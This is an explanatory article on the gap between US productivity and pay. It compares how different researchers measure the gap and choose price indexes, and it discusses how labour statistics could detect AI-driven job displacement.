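# The gap between productivity and pay, and how early AI job displacement could be detected

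## What do productivity, pay and displacement mean in the statistics?

The productivity-pay gap, which economists also call decoupling, is the difference between growth in what an hour of work produces and growth in what workers receive for that hour, over the same years. In the United States, productivity and pay rose together for several decades from the 1940s but have drawn apart since the 1970s, according to a 2017 article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles most American labour-market figures. Economists disagree about how large the gap is now, and much of the disagreement comes from definitions. A newer question is whether labour-market statistics would show it if artificial intelligence (AI) began to take over people's work, and how soon. Both subjects use a few everyday words that have narrower meanings in the statistics.

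### Productivity

Labour productivity is real output (the quantity of goods and services, with price changes taken out) divided by hours worked. The official American definition is in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. The hours are those of everyone who works in the sector, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. Statisticians start from the hours employers pay for, subtract paid time off and add the off-the-clock work of salaried staff.

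The best-known series cover businesses rather than the whole economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*, the business-sector series excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves. Businesses accounted for about 77 percent of gross domestic product in 2024.

Labour productivity does not measure how hard or how skilfully people work. A warehouse that installs a conveyor belt will have higher labour productivity even if its staff do exactly what they did before. Better management also raises it, as does running a half-idle plant at full capacity. A rise in labour productivity therefore doesn't show how much of the extra output came from the workers themselves.

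Some studies measure productivity as output per worker instead of output per hour. *Decoupling of Wages from Productivity* (Schwellnus, Kappeler and Pionnier, 2017), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), does this for 24 mostly rich countries. By this measure, a shift towards part-time work lowers productivity even if output per hour stays the same.

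Ordinary productivity figures are gross, meaning they count all output, including the part that only offsets wear on existing capital. Net productivity subtracts that part, called depreciation. If an hour of work yields $50 of output and $8 of it goes to replace worn-out machines and obsolete software, net output per hour is $42. The case for using the net figure is that only the $42 can raise living standards. When depreciation takes a growing share of output, net productivity grows more slowly than gross, and the gap with pay looks smaller. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank whose charts of the gap are widely known, uses net productivity valued at consumer prices in *Growing inequalities reflecting growing employer power have generated a productivity-pay gap*.

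### Pay

Compensation is wages and salaries plus benefits and employers' social insurance contributions. The official American measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes tips, bonuses, severance pay, meals and transit subsidies, employer payments into pension funds, and some stock options when employees exercise them. Self-employed people have no payslip separating their earnings from the return on their business, so the agency assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector.

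Average pay, or the mean, is total pay divided by total hours or by the number of workers. Median pay is the pay of the worker in the middle, with half of all workers earning more and half earning less. The mean is normally higher because a few very large salaries raise it without changing the median. The difference between them varies considerably by country. *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013* (Uguccioni and Sharpe, 2016) puts the mean hourly wage at about 140 percent of the median in the United States in 2013, and at about 104 percent in Denmark in 2010.

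Economists who write about the "typical worker" usually mean the median worker. Some instead use average pay for production and nonsupervisory workers, because employers report it every month. This measure is still a mean, but it leaves out managers. In November 2026, average hourly earnings in the private sector were $38.10 for all employees and $32.86 for production and nonsupervisory workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

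To compare pay or output across years, economists divide the money figure by a price index, which is called a deflator when used this way. A consumer price index tracks the prices of what households buy, and an output price index tracks the prices of what businesses produce. The two diverge because they cover different goods. American-made machine tools and exports count only in the output index, while imports that households buy count only in the consumer index. Official productivity figures use output prices, and official figures for real hourly compensation use consumer prices. The two series can therefore diverge because of prices alone, even if pay is fair.

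The labour share is the part of income or output that goes to workers as compensation. The rest goes to the owners of capital, to depreciation and to certain taxes. The share needs no deflator because its numerator and denominator are both in current dollars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* points out that a chief executive's compensation and a low-wage worker's both count as labour income. The share can therefore hold steady while pay shifts from low-wage workers to chief executives.

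### How the pieces fit together

These quantities are tied to each other by arithmetic. Take five totals for an economy in a given year: W, all compensation in current dollars; Y, all output in current dollars; H, all hours worked; P, the output price index; and C, the consumer price index. Then, as Uguccioni and Sharpe set it out in slightly different letters:

W / (C × H) = Y / (P × H) × W / Y × P / C

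The left side is average hourly compensation adjusted for consumer prices, or what an average hour's pay will buy. On the right, the first term is labour productivity, the second is the labour share, and the third is the ratio of output prices to consumer prices. Y and P each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, and the equation holds for any values without relying on a theory of wages.

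The price ratio, P / C, is the price of what workers make divided by the price of what they buy. Economists call it labour's terms of trade. A fall in the ratio hurts workers, just as it hurts a country when its exports get cheaper and its imports get more expensive.

One more factor leads from the average worker to the middle one:

median pay per hour = average pay per hour × (median pay / mean pay)

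This last step is less reliable than the others. Surveys that show how pay varies between workers mostly cover wages and not benefits, so nobody observes the median worker's full compensation directly. Schwellnus and colleagues approximate it by multiplying average compensation by the ratio of median to mean wages. This assumes that including benefits would leave the ratio unchanged. Uguccioni and Sharpe compare productivity with median earnings instead, so they need an extra term for employers' social contributions. They note that this term also captures mismatches between household surveys and national accounts.

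An invented example shows how much the factors can matter. Over some decades, productivity doubles and the labour share falls from 63 to 57 percent. Consumer prices rise about 11 percent more than output prices, so the price ratio falls to 0.90 of its old value. The ratio of median to mean pay falls to 0.80 of its old value.

| Change | Multiply by | Running result (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity doubles | 2.00 | 2.00 |
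| Labour share falls from 63% to 57% | 0.905 | 1.81 |
| Output prices fall relative to consumer prices | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Median pay falls relative to mean pay | 0.80 | 1.30 |

Productivity rises 100 percent, average pay about 63 percent and median pay about 30 percent. From the same data, one economist could correctly report a gap of 37 percentage points using average pay, and another a gap of 70 using median pay. A third might deflate pay with output prices, as Schwellnus and colleagues do, which removes the price ratio from the comparison. Average pay then rises 81 percent, and the remaining 19-point gap is entirely due to the fall in the labour share.

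How many of the 70 points are attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the factors are applied, because they multiply. In the table, the price ratio removes 18 points, but it would remove only 14 if it came last, after the median-to-mean ratio. Analysts avoid this problem by using logarithms, which add up in any order, or annual growth rates, which do so approximately. In logarithms, the labour share accounts for about 23 percent of the median worker's shortfall in this example, prices for about 25 percent, and the widening gap between median and mean for about 52 percent.

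Textbook theory is needed only for claims about how the terms behave. If the labour share is constant and the two price indexes move together, average pay must grow at the same rate as productivity. Economists long considered a constant labour share a fair description of reality, so the divergence puzzled them. The identity can show which term moved but not why. Uguccioni and Sharpe warn against reading their own decomposition as evidence of cause, because establishing cause would require a model of what drives each term.

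### Displacement

Official US statistics define displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their position or shift was abolished. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), the latest report from a survey that runs every two years, counts 7.4 million of them between 2023 and 2025. Technology is not one of the listed reasons. A worker replaced by software would probably be counted under "position or shift abolished", along with people who lost their jobs in an ordinary reorganisation.

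Research on automation needs to define displacement as the loss of work because technology takes over tasks. This definition excludes job losses from recessions or foreign competition but includes work that disappears without anyone losing a job. Displacement can happen in three ways, each of which shows up in different records.

Besides the displacement survey, the main record of layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which employers report each month how many people they hired and how many left. A large enough wave of layoffs would also lower the monthly payroll count.

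An employer can also cut jobs by not hiring. For example, a clerk retires, software takes over the clerk's tasks, and the firm never advertises the post. No layoff is recorded, and nobody is displaced in the official sense. The person who loses out is whoever would have got the job, often someone just out of education, who may not know it ever existed. The signs to look for are fewer job advertisements, fewer hires, and falling employment of young workers in particular occupations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that researchers have turned to payroll companies' data, tax records and online postings for junior roles to study this. Unemployment figures help only partly, since they leave out anyone who wants a job but has not looked for one in the past four weeks.

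In the third case, the worker keeps the job, but the employer cuts the hours or the pay. The number of jobs does not change, so any evidence will be in hours and earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an average private-sector workweek of 34.4 hours in November 2026, and 4.5 million people working part time "for economic reasons". That category includes both people whose employers had reduced their hours and people who wanted full-time work but could not find it, so it mixes this form of displacement with the previous one. Freelancers are even harder to track, because surveys of employers mostly miss them.

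Neither the payroll counts nor the main survey of jobs by occupation shows why employment changed. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of AI therefore rely on comparisons, most of which use a measure called AI exposure. This score measures how much of an occupation's work could be done, or is already being done, with AI. In the simplest version, a researcher lists the occupation's tasks, judges whether AI can do each one, and takes the proportion it can do, so four tasks out of ten gives a score of 0.4. Scores based on what AI could do and scores based on what people already use it for can rank the same occupations differently. Neither kind is a forecast of job losses, because an occupation can score high whether AI replaces its workers or helps them do more.

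The labour share bears on both measurement problems. If a company replaces half its clerks with software and sells as much as before, its wage bill shrinks while its output holds steady, so W / Y falls. A falling labour share may therefore be a sign that machines are replacing workers, as commentators often assume, but it can have other causes. In a 2017 article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics included automation among the plausible explanations, along with offshoring and capital that wears out or becomes obsolete faster, either of which can lower the share without a machine taking over anyone's tasks. The economists Stansbury and Summers, who examined the American gap in the same year, found little support for explanations that rest on technology alone. AI could also displace clerks without moving the labour share, if pay rose for the engineers who stayed.

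## How large is the gap between productivity and pay, and why do published figures disagree?

American productivity rose 93 percent between the last quarter of 1979 and the first quarter of 2026, while a typical worker's pay rose 34 percent, according to the best-known estimate, the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (updated July 2026). The institute's later *The widening productivity-pay gap* extends the figures to the third quarter of 2026 and puts the increases at 96 and 33 percent, because productivity kept rising while pay slipped. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, found a similar divergence in official figures for the first half of the year.

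Other researchers using the same kinds of federal statistics report anything from almost no gap to one twice as wide. Winship (2024), in *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 years*, a paper for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, found that average pay had almost kept up with productivity since 1948. Sherk (2013), in *Productivity and Compensation*, reached a similar conclusion for the conservative Heritage Foundation. At the other extreme, American Compass' *A Guide to Labor Supply* (2023) reports that wages rose 1 percent in fifty years. American Compass is also conservative, so the disagreement isn't simply between left and right.

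The studies cover different years, so their totals are hard to compare. The last column of the table therefore gives annual productivity growth minus annual pay growth, calculated from each study's totals.

| Estimate | Period | Workers whose pay counts | Pay measure | Deflator | Output | Productivity / pay growth | Gap per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The widening productivity-pay gap* | 1979–2026 | Production and nonsupervisory, private sector | Average compensation | Consumer prices for both | Net, whole economy | 96% / 33% | 0.8 |
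| Economic Policy Institute, median worker | 1979–2019 | All workers | Median compensation | Consumer prices for both | Net, whole economy | 60% / 16% | 0.8 |
| Winship, average | 1948–2022 | All employees, nonfarm business | Average compensation | Output prices for both | Net, nonfarm business | 310% / 290% | 0.1 |
| Winship, median worker | 1973–2022 | Private nonfarm employees | Median compensation | Output prices for both | Net, nonfarm business | 111% / 50% | 0.7 |
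| Sherk | 1973–2012 | All workers, nonfarm business | Average compensation | Output prices for both | Gross, nonfarm business | 100% / 77% | 0.3 |
| American Compass | 1972–2022 | Production and nonsupervisory, private sector | Average wages, without benefits | Consumer prices for pay, output prices for productivity | Gross, nonfarm business | over 140% / 1% | 1.7 |

Winship appears twice in the table because the paper compares productivity with both average and median pay. Productivity reached 4.1 times its 1948 level, and average compensation reached 3.9 times. Median pay grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly than productivity, close to the Economic Policy Institute's 0.8, although the two estimates use different sectors, price indexes and years. The largest differences in the table come from whose pay the researcher counts and whether productivity and pay are measured on the same basis.

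### Why one institute's figures change

The Economic Policy Institute has changed its method more than once, and old versions of its chart still circulate. In 2015 it reported that net productivity had grown 72.2 percent between 1973 and 2014, while the median worker's compensation had grown 8.7 percent. To adjust for inflation, that comparison used output prices for productivity and consumer prices for pay, so part of the gap came from the difference between the two indexes. Since August 2021 the institute has used consumer prices for both, according to the notes to its *Productivity–Pay Tracker*. The gap in its chart now reflects only inequality among workers and between workers and owners of capital.

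A later change to the institute's figures lowered the ratio of productivity growth to pay growth but barely changed the gap between them. The 2021 tracker put productivity growth since 1979 at 3.5 times pay growth. Fortune (2024) cited newer figures from the institute of 80.9 percent for productivity and 29.4 percent for pay, a ratio of 2.7. The lower ratio does not necessarily mean that workers caught up, because the editions also differ over the same years. For 1979 to 2019, the institute's 2021 figures show productivity up 60 percent and nonsupervisory pay up 14 percent, a gap of 46 percentage points. The July 2026 tracker shows increases of 69 and 24 percent, a gap of 45 points.

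The price index is probably the main reason the figures differ. The Economic Policy Institute's *Productivity and pay indexes* (2025) uses a chained consumer price index, which accounts for households switching away from goods that become more expensive. It usually shows less inflation than the index the institute used before, and lower inflation raises measured growth in both pay and productivity. Ratios such as "3.5 times as much" are very sensitive to the choice of index because they divide by pay growth, which is small.

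### Whose pay, and whose output

American Compass's finding of near-zero wage growth is the easiest to explain. Its measurement choices widen the gap between productivity and pay in three ways. Its pay figure covers only production and nonsupervisory employees, about four-fifths of the private-sector workforce, while its productivity figure covers everyone who works in nonfarm businesses, including managers and the self-employed. The pay figure also omits benefits, and American Compass adjusts it with a price index that has risen faster than the one for output.

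Sherk measured how much such choices matter by changing them one after another. Between 1973 and 2012, productivity doubled while the real hourly wages of production and nonsupervisory workers fell 7 percent, a gap of 107 percentage points. Replacing those wages with the average compensation of all workers turned the 7 percent fall into a 30 percent rise. Switching to a different consumer price index, which the government builds mainly from business sales records, increased the rise to 56 percent, and switching to output prices increased it to 77 percent. Changing the workers and pay measure removed 37 points of the gap and changing the price index removed 47, leaving 23.

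Sherk attributes most of those 23 points to depreciation and to errors in import prices. The case for depreciation is good. Output per hour in the whole economy rose 69 percent before subtracting depreciation and 58 percent after, although using the same price index for both shrinks the difference to about 5 points. If statisticians overstate what businesses pay for imported parts, they will credit domestic workers with output that foreign suppliers produced. The case for this explanation is much weaker, because the estimates Sherk cites cover only manufacturing from 1997 to 2007, and nobody had measured the error elsewhere.

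Using different price indexes for productivity and pay can create a gap even when both measures cover the same workers. Winship updated a chart from the Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, that covers all nonfarm business workers in both measures. It shows productivity growing nearly fivefold between 1947 and 2022 and average compensation just over threefold, because it uses different price indexes and ignores depreciation.

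The Economic Policy Institute also rejects the cruder comparisons. The Economic Policy Institute's *Accounting for nonsupervisory workers’ benefits barely changes pay trends* sets every series to 100 in 1979 and follows them to 2022:

| Series | Level in 2022 (1979 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Nonfarm business productivity | 220 |
| Whole-economy productivity | 193 |
| Whole-economy productivity, net, at consumer prices | 165 |
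| Average compensation, nonfarm business | 151 |
| Nonsupervisory compensation | 115 |

The top and bottom lines are 105 points apart, but the institute counts only the 50 points between net productivity and nonsupervisory compensation. It describes its choice to measure the whole economy rather than nonfarm business as conservative, because including government and nonprofit organisations, where official statistics record slower productivity growth, lowers the overall growth figure.

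Winship still objects to the whole-economy figure because it includes the output of government employees and the self-employed but not their pay. It also includes housing, even the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which no employee produces. Housing has grown faster than the parts of the economy where employees do most of the work, so including it makes pay appear to lag even if every employer pays staff in line with what they produce.

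In a 2015 briefing, the Economic Policy Institute answers with the example of a firm whose entire income of $250,000 goes to five workers, who earn $50,000 each. The next year, the firm's income doubles to $500,000. Four workers still earn $50,000, and the fifth earns $300,000. Average pay has kept up with the firm's income, but four of the five workers have gained nothing. The institute wants to measure this difference, which doesn't show up in an average of everyone's pay.

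This is a good reason to leave highly paid managers out of the pay figure, but it doesn't address the objection about housing, which would distort the comparison whichever workers were chosen. But that distortion doesn't seem to explain much of the typical worker's shortfall. Winship's own median comparison excludes housing, government and the self-employed, and the shortfall is still 0.7 points a year.

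### Splitting the gap into parts

The Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to gap between median hourly compensation and productivity growth, 1979-2019* shows how much each factor contributes to the gap. Gross productivity grew 1.56 percent a year over those four decades, while the median worker's compensation grew 0.38 percent, a gap of 1.18 percentage points a year.

Subtracting depreciation lowers productivity growth to 1.36 percent, and measuring the same output at consumer prices lowers it to 1.18 percent. Average compensation grew 0.99 percent, and the difference is the fall in labour's share of income. The last and largest step, from 0.99 to 0.38 percent, comes from pay growing faster at the top than in the middle.

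The proportions vary a good deal between periods. All figures below are in percentage points a year, and a negative number means the factor narrowed the gap.

| | 1973–79 | 1979–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 1979–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of compensation | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Fall in labour share | −0.28 | 0.14 | −0.53 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Consumer prices rising faster than output prices | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
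| Depreciation | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Total gap (rounded) | 0.94 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

Unequal pay growth explains just over half of the gap for 1979–2019, and it was by far the largest factor before 2000. The labour share mattered little until then, and its rise in the late 1990s helped workers. From 2000 to 2007, a fall in the labour share was the largest single cause of the gap. Prices contributed more in the earlier years and almost nothing after 2007. The choice of price index therefore matters much more in studies of the 1980s and 1990s than in studies of the years since 2007.

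The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how workers are doing. The median worker's compensation grew fastest in 1995–2000, at 1.09 percent a year, but productivity growth also sped up, so the gap was nearly as wide as in 1979–95, when compensation barely grew. After 2007, median compensation grew just 0.33 percent a year, yet the gap was at its narrowest, mainly because productivity growth had halved.

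The institute blames the gap on policy, including tolerance of high unemployment, a lower real minimum wage and weaker unions, but the decomposition cannot test that explanation.

### The choice of starting year

Most accounts of the gap begin in the 1970s, after a period in which pay and productivity supposedly rose together. In the institute's current series, which uses 1948 as its base, the two were level in 1960. Productivity was already 14 percent above pay by the end of 1979, and it is now 67 percent above. The 1970s are a reasonable starting point, though pay and productivity tracked each other less closely before then than the usual description suggests.

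Winship goes back further and argues that pay in the post-war decades was too high to serve as a benchmark. Winship estimates that the median worker's compensation grew 38 percent more than productivity between 1929 and 1948, and was still 21 percent ahead in 1973. Winship attributes this to New Deal labour laws, the spread of unions, wartime controls and a widely shared belief that a man's wage should support a family. If pay had tracked productivity from 1929 to 1973 and then reached its actual 2022 level, it would have risen 72 percent after 1973 instead of 50. Productivity rose 111 percent over the same period, so this would remove more than a third of the gap.

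This calculation depends on the assumption that workers earned what they should have in 1929. It is not obvious why 1929 is a better baseline than 1948, especially as the richest Americans received an unusually large share of income in the late 1920s. The calculation does show that "falling behind" always means relative to some earlier relationship between pay and productivity, and that nobody has established which earlier relationship was normal.

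### Other countries

Productivity has also outpaced pay outside the United States, though the American gap is pronounced. In *Decoupling of Wage Growth and Productivity Growth?*, Pessoa and Van Reenen (2013) compared the United States and the United Kingdom over about four decades, using two measures. Gross decoupling is the gap between productivity, adjusted for output prices, and the median wage, adjusted for consumer prices. Net decoupling is the gap between productivity and average compensation, both adjusted for output prices. ("Net" here does not refer to depreciation.) They found substantial gross decoupling in the United States and less in the United Kingdom, where there was almost no net decoupling. Unequal pay growth and the growth of benefits, such as employers' pension contributions, contributed to gross decoupling in both countries, while differences between price indexes contributed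 only in the United States.

The OECD study by Schwellnus and colleagues found that median pay lagged productivity in most of the countries it covered over roughly the two decades to 2013. Unequal pay growth was a more common cause than a falling labour share. The ratio of median to average wages fell in all but two of the countries, while the labour share fell in about two-thirds and rose slightly in the rest.

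### Disagreements about facts and about the question

Much of the American argument is between people answering different questions. Oren Cass, the chief economist of American Compass, replied to Winship that nobody had disputed the link between average pay and productivity, and that Winship had conceded the point that mattered in his median figures. Dean Baker, an economist at the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), has appeared on both sides. Sherk cited Baker among those who find that pay and productivity grew together. In CEPR's *The Productivity-Pay Gap and Phony Debates* (2024), Baker defended the claim that the gap exists and criticised attempts to cast doubt on it. The two positions are compatible if the first is about average pay, because Baker specifies that the second is about the typical worker's pay.

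Someone who wants to know whether employers as a whole pay workers in line with the value of their output should use average compensation, net output and a single output price index. The comparison then reduces to the labour share. Winship's 3.9 against 4.1 means that employees' share of net output in this sector was about 5 percent smaller in 2022 than in 1948, so pay almost kept up with the value of output, at least over that long period. Typical pay and consumer prices are the right measures for judging whether economic growth has raised most workers' living standards, and they show that it has done so much less than it could have. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, observed that small differences in chart labels can conceal quite different concepts, even when all the data are official.

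The bigger factual dispute is over why the median worker fell behind. Winship suspects that the median worker's productivity grew more slowly than the average. If it rose only 50 percent after 1973, the median worker's pay kept pace with it. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from differences between firms. In one British study that Winship cites, productivity between the late 1980s and the late 1990s rose 49 percent at firms near the top of the range and 34 percent at the middle firm, and wages spread out similarly.

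The Economic Policy Institute had already argued against this explanation in 2015. About 40 percent of productivity growth since 1979 came from workers having more and better equipment, and cashiers got bar-code scanners just as doctors got imaging machines. The typical worker also became more educated and experienced. Even for workers between the 90th and 95th percentiles of earnings, annual earnings rose only 37 percent between 1979 and 2013, while net productivity rose 62 percent. Measured at consumer prices, productivity rose about 51 percent, which still leaves a large gap, and it would be odd if such well-paid workers had not become more productive.

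Neither side can measure what an individual worker adds to output. Output per worker at a firm also depends on its equipment, its management and the prices it can charge, so the British figures don't show that the staff of middling firms became relatively less capable. More schooling also doesn't prove that workers produced more. The institute's evidence about high earners is harder to dismiss, because slow productivity growth among ordinary workers would not explain it.

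## Which prices should be used to adjust pay and output for inflation?

Small differences in inflation add up to large differences in measured pay. Suppose hourly pay grows 4 percent a year for 40 years, from $10 to about $48. If consumer prices rise 3.0 percent a year, the $48 buys what $14.72 bought at the start, a real gain of about 47 percent. If an economist instead adjusts pay for output prices, which rise 2.6 percent a year in this example, the gain is about 72 percent.

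If output per hour in current dollars also grows 4 percent a year, workers' share of income never changes. The official method, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011) applies it, adjusts productivity with output prices and pay with consumer prices. It would show productivity rising 72 percent and pay rising 47 percent, a 25-point gap that comes entirely from the difference between the two price indexes.

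### Why consumer and output prices diverge

Businesses buy most machine tools and servers, so these goods count heavily in output prices but hardly at all in consumer prices. The measured price of computing equipment has fallen a lot, partly because statisticians treat a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. This fall holds down output prices relative to consumer prices.

Trade can make consumer prices rise faster or slower than output prices. If imported oil becomes more expensive, households pay more for petrol, but the price of what American workers produce need not rise as much. Cheaper imported clothing has the opposite effect. Export prices count only towards output prices.

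Housing has a large weight in consumer indexes, but the business-sector output index leaves out owner-occupied homes. When rents rise faster than other prices, consumer inflation tends to exceed inflation in business output.

The last cause is the formula each index uses. The main consumer price index tracks a basket of goods whose proportions change only when statisticians update it, while output indexes allow for changes in what people buy as prices move. Some of the measured difference therefore reflects a flaw in the consumer index rather than a loss to workers. Winship cites Sherk's finding that consumer and output prices have moved similarly when statisticians measure both well. In Sherk's step-by-step comparison, switching from one consumer index to another removed 26 of the 47 points that came from prices, before any switch to output prices.

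The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap, the labor share, and the price deflator* shows how much prices have contributed to the gap in the nonfarm business sector. The figures are the percentage points a year by which average hourly compensation lagged productivity. A negative number means the factor helped compensation catch up.

| Period | Total lag | From prices | From labour share |
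|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1973–90 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| 2000–15 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Prices account for about nine-tenths of pay's lag behind productivity in 1973–90 and all of it in the 1990s, but less than half after 2000. The Economic Policy Institute's decomposition attributes much less of the post-2000 lag to prices, probably because it uses the price of all net output, including housing and government services, instead of the price of business output alone.

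### The main indexes

News reports usually quote the CPI-U, the consumer price index for all urban consumers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every month but does not revise past figures when methods improve, so a long run of CPI-U figures mixes old methods with new ones. The CPI-U rose 13.3 percent in the year to December 1979, while a series that applies modern methods shows a rise of 10.9 percent. Much of the difference is due to housing, because the old method counted house prices and mortgage interest as consumer prices.

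That second series, the CPI-U-RS (RS stands for "research series"), applies current methods to prices back to December 1978, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Better Data Means Better Policy*. It shows less inflation than the CPI-U in the 1980s and 1990s, so using it to adjust pay raises measured pay growth over those decades. The two series are nearly identical for later years.

Both indexes now account for shoppers who switch between similar products, such as two kinds of apple, but neither accounts for those who switch from apples to oranges. The chained CPI does, because it uses spending data from both before and after prices changed. Since those data arrive late, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes a preliminary figure and revises it later. The chained CPI goes back only to December 1999. It usually shows lower inflation than the CPI-U, so pay growth looks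 faster when adjusted with it.

The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, also allows for consumers switching between products as prices change. It covers both what households buy themselves and what others buy for them, such as medical care that employers and government pay for. Pay adjusted with this index usually grows faster than pay adjusted with the other three consumer measures.

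Pew Research Center applied all four to the same pay figures. Median weekly earnings rose from $482 in December 1999 to $1,040 in December 2025, before adjustment for inflation.

| Index | Rise in prices | Real rise in median weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| CPI-U | 93% | 12% |
| CPI-U-RS | 94% | 11% |
| Chained CPI | 80% | 20% |
| PCE | 77% | 22% |

The choice of consumer index alone doubles the real gain, and over shorter periods it can turn a gain into a loss. The Hamilton Project tracked four measures of pay from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2024. All four rose when adjusted with the PCE index, but one fell when adjusted with the CPI.

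An output deflator measures the average price of what the economy, or one sector, produces. Statisticians calculate it by dividing the current-dollar value of output by their estimate of its real quantity. It has usually risen more slowly than the CPI, so pay adjusted with it shows faster growth. According to the Economic Policy Institute, average hourly compensation rose 42.5 percent between 1973 and 2014 when adjusted for consumer prices and 63.3 percent when adjusted for output prices. Net productivity rose 72.2 percent, so the difference between consumer and output prices accounts for about 21 of the 30 percentage points between productivity and average pay growth.

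When heating oil becomes more expensive and people buy less of it, the chained CPI still counts the higher price but gives it less weight. House Ways and Means Committee Democrats objected to chained indexes, arguing that a household that buys sweaters because heating oil has become too expensive has accepted a lower standard of living. That is true, but it isn't a strong objection to using the index here, since an index based on the old purchases would overstate how much money the household needs to be as well off as before.

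A more serious problem is that inflation differs between rich and poor households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparison of R-C-CPI-I inflation rates by index population, 2006–22* puts inflation at 2.50 percent a year for the fifth of people with the lowest incomes and 2.09 percent for the fifth with the highest. At those rates, prices rise over sixteen years by about 48 percent for the lowest fifth and 39 percent for the highest. Inflation for the middle fifth was 2.23 percent, very close to the overall rate of 2.21 percent. A general index is therefore adequate for the median worker but makes low-paid workers' gains look too large.

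### What the choice does across industries

In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared productivity and hourly compensation in 183 industries from 1987 to 2015. When it adjusted compensation for inflation with the CPI, productivity grew faster than compensation in 83 percent of the industries. When it instead used the price of each industry's own output, the gap narrowed in 87 percent of the industries that had a gap.

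In power generation, for example, output per hour rose 134 percent. Hourly compensation rose 82 percent when adjusted for inflation using the industry's own prices, and 33 percent using consumer prices. The 52-point gap between output and the first compensation figure reflects a fall in the share of the industry's revenue that went to workers. The 49-point gap between the two compensation figures arose because electricity prices rose more slowly than consumer prices.

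Computer manufacturing is the extreme case. Productivity grew 16.0 percent a year, while hourly compensation fell 3.4 percent a year when adjusted for consumer prices and rose 14.0 percent a year when adjusted for output prices. Over 28 years, an hour's pay lost about three-fifths of its purchasing power for consumer goods, but the amount of computing equipment it could buy grew roughly 39-fold. Both figures are correct, but workers spend little of their pay on computers, so the output-price figure doesn't measure their standard of living. The consumer-price figure is a poor guide to whether manufacturers kept more of their revenue, because workers' share of that revenue fell by only 1.7 percent a year.

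In hospitals, the price effect was the opposite. Productivity grew 0.5 percent a year, while compensation grew 1.5 percent when adjusted for consumer prices but only 0.4 percent when adjusted for hospital prices. A likely reason is the Baumol effect. Hospitals have to compete for staff with industries where productivity is growing faster, so they raise pay and charge more for their services.

Competition for workers also makes pay, measured at consumer prices, vary much less between industries than productivity does. Across the nine broad sectors in the study, pay growth ranged from −0.2 to 1.5 percent a year and productivity growth from 0.5 to 5.0 percent. An industry with unusually fast productivity growth will therefore almost always show a large gap at consumer prices, even if workers keep their share of its revenue. In the industries where productivity outpaced pay, median productivity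 growth was 1.9 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent in the rest. The finding that 83 percent of industries had a gap is therefore weak evidence that 83 percent underpaid their workers.

Advocates of output prices have also read too much into the study. *Much Publicized Gap Between Productivity Growth and Wage Growth* (2017), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, concluded that productivity and wages were very much in line once the deflators matched. But matching the deflators narrowed most of the gaps without closing them. When pay and output share a deflator, any remaining gap equals the fall in the labour share, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the labour share fell in 77 percent of the industries. (The study's closing paragraph gives 83 percent for the matched comparison, which is hard to reconcile with that count.) In the median industry, prices and the labour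 share each accounted for about 0.6 percentage points of the gap a year, so matching the deflators removes roughly half of a typical gap.

### The case for output prices

The argument for using output prices is based on how firms decide whether to hire. A firm gains from another hour of work if the extra output sells for more than the hour costs, so it compares pay with the price of its own product, not with the prices of what its staff buy. In a competitive market, pay should end up equal to the value of what the last worker hired adds, so if that value rises 10 percent, pay should too.

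Suppose a factory's workers produce 20 percent more machine tools per hour, the tools' price stays the same, and the workers' pay rises 20 percent. If more expensive imported oil raises consumer prices by 10 percent, the workers' purchasing power rises only 9 percent. A chart comparing productivity growth of 20 percent with pay growth of 9 percent would suggest that the factory's owners kept the 11-point difference, even though they kept none of it.

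Winship argues that, for the whole economy, consumer prices are the wrong measure of the value of what workers produce, because American firms also sell to other businesses, governments and foreigners, and American households buy many goods from abroad. Winship accepts that an economist could skip the inflation adjustment, since comparing pay and output in current dollars gives the same relative result as adjusting both by the same price index. Using a different adjustment for each distorts the comparison.

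The argument is sound, but matching growth rates show only that the division of income between workers and owners has not changed, not that workers are paid what they are worth. Pay and productivity would have grown at the same rate even if employers had underpaid everyone by a tenth in 1948 and still did so today.

### The case for consumer prices

People care about productivity growth largely because it can raise living standards. For this reason, the Economic Policy Institute argues that pay should be measured by what workers buy with it. Workers' real pay would have grown more if they bought machine tools as well as groceries, but they don't. Cheaper machine tools can eventually help households by making consumer goods cheaper or better, but consumer prices will then reflect that benefit.

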